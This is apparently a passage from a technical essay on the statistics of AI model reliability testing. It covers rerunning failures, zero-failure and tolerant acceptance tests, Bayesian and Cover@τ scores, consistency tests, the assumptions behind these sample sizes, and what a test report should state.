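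More reruns are needed when bad inputs are rarer. If only 0.1% of inputs always failed and the rest failed 1% of the time, an input that failed once would have a 9% chance of being one that always fails. That chance would rise to 91% after two failures in a row and 99.9% after three.

Rerunning only the failures catches every bad input in this example because the bad inputs never succeed. If they succeeded 30% of the time, about 30 of the 100 would pass their first run, and the tester would not rerun them. To estimate how many bad inputs passed, the tester should also rerun a random sample of the successes. A sample of 1,000 would contain about three bad inputs. About two of them would fail the second run, along with about ten ordinary inputs, and a few more runs on those dozen would distinguish the bad inputs from the ordinary ones.

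The tester should also calculate the average failure rate from the first runs alone. Including the reruns of failures would overstate it, because the inputs that fail most often get extra runs. In the original example, the average would come out at about 2.9% instead of 1.99%. To estimate the success probability of a rerun input, the tester should use only its reruns, because the input was selected for failing its first run.

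*Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, proposes a few runs on every question, followed by further runs in proportion to each question's observed standard deviation. This method, called Neyman allocation, works well for estimating an average over a fixed set of questions, but a question the model fails on every initial run has an observed standard deviation of zero and gets no more runs. A question the model always fails would therefore never get the runs that could confirm this. With two initial runs, half of the questions with p = 0.5 would also get no more runs because their two results would match.

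*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps sampling where estimates are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. In tests planned as 200 items with ten runs each, it removed 57% to 97% of the runs without changing the overall conclusions. It samples more cautiously when measured performance is close to zero, because rare successes matter there. Someone looking for rare failures would want the same caution when performance is close to 100%.

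### Setting a standard for the distribution

An acceptance rule can apply to the distribution of success probabilities instead of their average. For example, a company could require that at least 99% of inputs, weighted by how often they occur, have a success probability of 0.95 or more.

The simplest test of this rule accepts the model only if no run fails. To have 95% confidence in the result, the tester must make sure that any model that breaks the rule has at most a 5% chance of passing. The hardest such model to catch has a success probability just under 0.95 on 1% of inputs and never fails on the others. It fails on only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of requests. With one run per input, the tester needs

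0.9995^M ≤ 0.05, which gives M = 5,990 inputs.

With 59 runs on each input, a bad input has a 0.95^59 ≈ 0.0485 chance of passing them all, so the tester will catch it about 95% of the time. Each randomly drawn input then has about a 0.01 × 0.9515 chance of revealing a failure, so the tester needs 314 inputs, or 18,526 runs.

Running each input once takes fewer runs in total because one failure is enough to reject the model. In the 59-run test, the hardest model to catch would produce about nine failures on average, but on only about three inputs, and the second and third failures on an input don't change the result. In general, if p is the model's chance of passing a run on a given input and μ is the mean of p across inputs, the model passes a test of M inputs with N runs each with probability (E[p^N])^M. This is at least μ^(NM), its chance of passing the same number of runs when each uses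 a different input.

However, obtaining a new input can take more resources than running the model once. The 59-run test uses fewer resources than the single-run test when a new input takes more than about 2.2 times the resources of a run. When that ratio is between about 0.3 and 26, a test with ten runs on each of 746 inputs uses fewer resources than either.

### Tolerating scattered failures

Zero-failure tests reject many models that meet the standard. A model that succeeds with probability 0.999 on every input is far better than the rule requires, but it has only a 0.25% chance of completing 5,990 runs without a failure. The test in effect requires an average failure rate below 0.05%.

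With enough reruns, the tester can allow each input a few failures. In the last row of this table, the model passes if no input fails more than twice in 100 runs. Each of the four tests rejects a model that breaks the rule with 95% confidence.

| Inputs | Runs on each | Failures allowed per input | Total runs | Chance of passing if p = 0.999 everywhere | Chance of passing if p = 0.9999 everywhere |
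|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,990 | 1 | 0 | 5,990 | 0.25% | 55% |
| 746 | 10 | 0 | 7,460 | 0.06% | 47% |
| 314 | 59 | 0 | 18,526 | practically 0 | 16% |
| 339 | 100 | 2 | 33,900 | 95% | practically 100% |

The model with p = 0.999 would fail about 34 times in the 33,900 runs but would still usually pass the test, because its failures would be spread over many inputs. This test takes more than five times as many runs as the one that needs the fewest.

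Ruling out persistent failures takes much less work. Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than 1% of inputs have a success probability of 0.5 or lower. The tester runs 598 inputs five times each and accepts the model if no input fails three or more times. An input with a success probability of 0.5 fails at least three of five runs half the time, so if 1% of inputs are like this, the test has a 95% chance of rejecting the model.

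This test can distinguish between two models that both fail 1% of the time on average, and so would each fail about 30 of the 2,990 runs. A model that fails 1% of the time on every input has a 99.4% chance of passing, while one that always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the rest has a 0.2% chance.

Five runs per input are too few when scattered failures are more common. Model A, which succeeds 90% of the time on every input, has no persistent failures but would pass this test less than 1% of the time, because some input would almost certainly fail three times by chance. With 15 runs per input and up to seven failures allowed, it would pass 98% of the time.

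### Bayesian estimates

Another approach starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester believes about a success probability before the test, and updates it with each result. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, recommend this in place of pass@k. With a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, C successes in N runs give an estimate of

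(C + 1) / (N + 2),

and a credible interval, the range that contains the success probability with a chosen probability given the prior and the data. The benchmark score is the average of the estimates.

This score always ranks models in the same order as the ordinary average, because it equals (N × average + 1)/(N + 2), but it can differ considerably from that average when N is small. A model with an average of 90% would score 0.63 with one run per question and 0.79 with five, so a company should not compare the score with a fixed acceptance limit.

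Hariri and colleagues tested how many runs a stable ranking needs. In one simulation, each model answered 30 questions repeatedly, and two of the models had true averages of 0.608 and 0.621. The chance of ranking these two correctly was 83.7% after 80 runs per question and roughly 95% after about 199. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, rankings of 11 real models by the Bayesian score settled after an average of about 44 and 27 runs per question. Rankings by the best version of pass@k took about 70 and 49.

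Hariri and colleagues define the correct ranking of the real models as the ranking by their averages over 80 runs, so the comparison with pass@k favours the average. Pass@k measures something else and can legitimately rank models differently. The paper's credible intervals also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

Estimates of whether an input is a persistent failure depend heavily on the prior. A uniform prior implies that half of all inputs are persistent failures, with p below 0.5, before the first run. Under this prior, the chance that an input is a persistent failure is 75% after one failed run and 87.5% after two. In the two-stage example, where only 1% of inputs are bad, the correct figures were 50% and 99%. A prior based on the measured spread of success probabilities would do better.

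Hariri and colleagues also tried using an older model's results as the prior for its successor. In simulations, this improved the ranking when the new model had few runs, but too much old data made the ranking worse once the new model had more runs. Old results could be especially misleading about individual inputs, since an update can fix failures on some inputs and cause new ones on others.

### Measuring the share of reliable inputs

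*Beyond Pass@k* proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems with a success probability of at least τ. This score directly matches the acceptance rule above, which requires Cover@0.95 to be at least 99%.

At τ = 0.5, Model A scores 100% and Model B, which always fails on a tenth of inputs, scores 90%. At τ = 0.95, Model A scores 0% and Model B still scores 90%. A graph of Cover@τ against τ shows the whole distribution of per-input success rates, and the area under the graph is the average success rate. Models A and B have the same average, so the areas under their graphs are equal even though the graphs look very different.

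This score can be inaccurate because a tester has to estimate it from a limited number of runs. With ten runs per input, the observed success rate reaches 0.95 only if all ten succeed. Model A does this on 35% of inputs, so its measured Cover@0.95 would be 35% when the true value is zero. An input with p = 0.97, which should count, would miss the threshold 26% of the time. Testing more inputs does not correct these errors.

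*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) describes the same difficulty at low thresholds. When τ is no greater than 1/k, a single success in k runs reaches it, so the measured score equals pass@k. An input with p = 0.01 has an 18% chance of at least one success in 20 runs, and one success would count as reaching a threshold of 0.05.

The same work considers choosing the best of several models for each prompt. Luck can make this look much more useful than it is. If a tester ran five identical copies of Model A ten times each on each input, at least one copy would succeed in all ten runs on about 88% of inputs. The copies would seem to specialise in different inputs, but new runs of the copy chosen for each input would show that they don't.

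### Tests of consistency

Raj and colleagues propose a test of whether an agent is perfectly consistent. They score the agreement between runs on each input from 0 to 1, average the scores, subtract 1 and divide by the standard error of the average. They reject perfect consistency at the 5% level if the result is below −1.645.

The test result is undefined if an agent is perfectly consistent, because every score is 1 and the standard error is zero. If even one pair of runs disagrees, the agent is not perfectly consistent, and no test is needed to show it. Yet when only one input shows any disagreement, the formula gives exactly −1 however many inputs there are, so the test does not reject perfect consistency. On a large benchmark, it rejects only if at least three inputs show disagreement.

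Raj and colleagues ran two agents on software, database and function-calling tasks, and the size of the agreement score was more informative than the test. When they reworded the instructions, agreement in verdicts mostly stayed between 0.75 and 0.90. When they moved the description of a software issue into a simulated issue tracker that the agent had to query, agreement was 0.605 for an agent using Kimi-K2, and its success rate was only 25%.

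Raj and colleagues also suggest testing each input separately and reporting the share that are inconsistent. This could help a developer find inputs with mixed results, but not inputs that always fail, because the verdicts on those always agree.

The default plan for a budget of B runs is to test about √B inputs with about √B runs each. For 300 runs, that means roughly 17 inputs, which would miss a group of always-failing inputs that makes up 10% of demand about 17% of the time. The plan may suit a study of consistency, but a search for bad inputs should use more inputs and fewer runs per input.

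### When the calculations fail

All the sample sizes above assume independent runs, inputs drawn from the demand profile, a correct grader and an unchanged model.

The test assumes that runs are independent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that when repeated attempts are correlated, the usual formula overstates the chance of at least one success. By the same mathematics, it also overstates the chance of seeing at least one failure. In an extreme case, a server stores its first answer to each input and returns it every time, so 59 runs give no more information than one. The model that is hardest to catch would then pass the test with 314 inputs 85% of the time instead of 5%.

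Inputs can also be related. If 299 requests come from 30 templates and each template always passes or always fails, the test contains 30 independent observations. If there are no failures, the upper bound on the average failure rate is then 9.5% instead of 1%. Miller therefore advises reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions.

When test inputs are drawn at random from user requests, a rare kind of request may be missing by chance. If it makes up 1% of requests, 299 draws contain about three examples on average and have a 5% chance of containing none. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate on that kind alone is below 1%, the tester would need 299 runs without a failure, each on a different example of it. Choosing inputs that seem likely to fail helps find failures, but the tester must reweight the results before using them to estimate the overall rate.

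The test needs a correct grader. If a grader wrongly fails one good run in 1,000, a perfect model has only a 0.25% chance of passing the 5,990-run test. Missed failures are more dangerous. If the grader randomly misses one failure in ten, the tester can compensate by using 333 inputs instead of 299. But if it always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, new inputs and reruns won't reveal the error, so somebody has to read a sample of the runs that passed.

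The test requires an unchanged model. If a provider updates the model halfway through, the results mix data from two models. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting after a repair. The retest needs new inputs, because success on the inputs that prompted the repair shows only that the model now handles those inputs.

A tester also must not repeat the test until the model passes. A model with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, but if the tester repeats the test on ten fresh samples of 299 runs each, the chance that at least one has no failures rises to 40%.

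### What to report

Milletarì and Kundu recommend publishing the average success rate, pass@k and pass^k together, with their uncertainty and enough per-task detail to show which tasks got worse. The most useful addition would be the number of inputs with each success count from 0 to N. If every input has equal weight, readers can use these numbers to calculate all three scores, the intraclass correlation and the measured share of inputs above any threshold. Reporting how many tasks were never, sometimes or always solved is also helpful, but the middle group can include both tasks the model usually fails and tasks it nearly always gets right.

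A test report should also describe how the testers chose the inputs, what period or group of users the inputs represent, how many are related to each other, and which ones they excluded. For a two-stage test, it should give the results of first runs and reruns separately and state the rule for choosing which inputs to rerun. It should give the exact model version, prompt, tools and sampling settings, the definition of failure, and the result of any check on the grader.

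Wang asks researchers to say whether an error bar covers the randomness of repeated answers, the choice of questions or both, and whether it applies to one model's score or to the difference between two. Anyone reporting an acceptance test should state the rule, the confidence level and the number of earlier attempts. For example, a company could report that it fixed the rule in advance, drew 598 requests at random from the previous month's traffic, ran each five times and found none that failed more than twice. A reader could then conclude, with 95% confidence, that the model usually fails on less than 1% of that month's requests, provided that the grader was right and the runs were independent.
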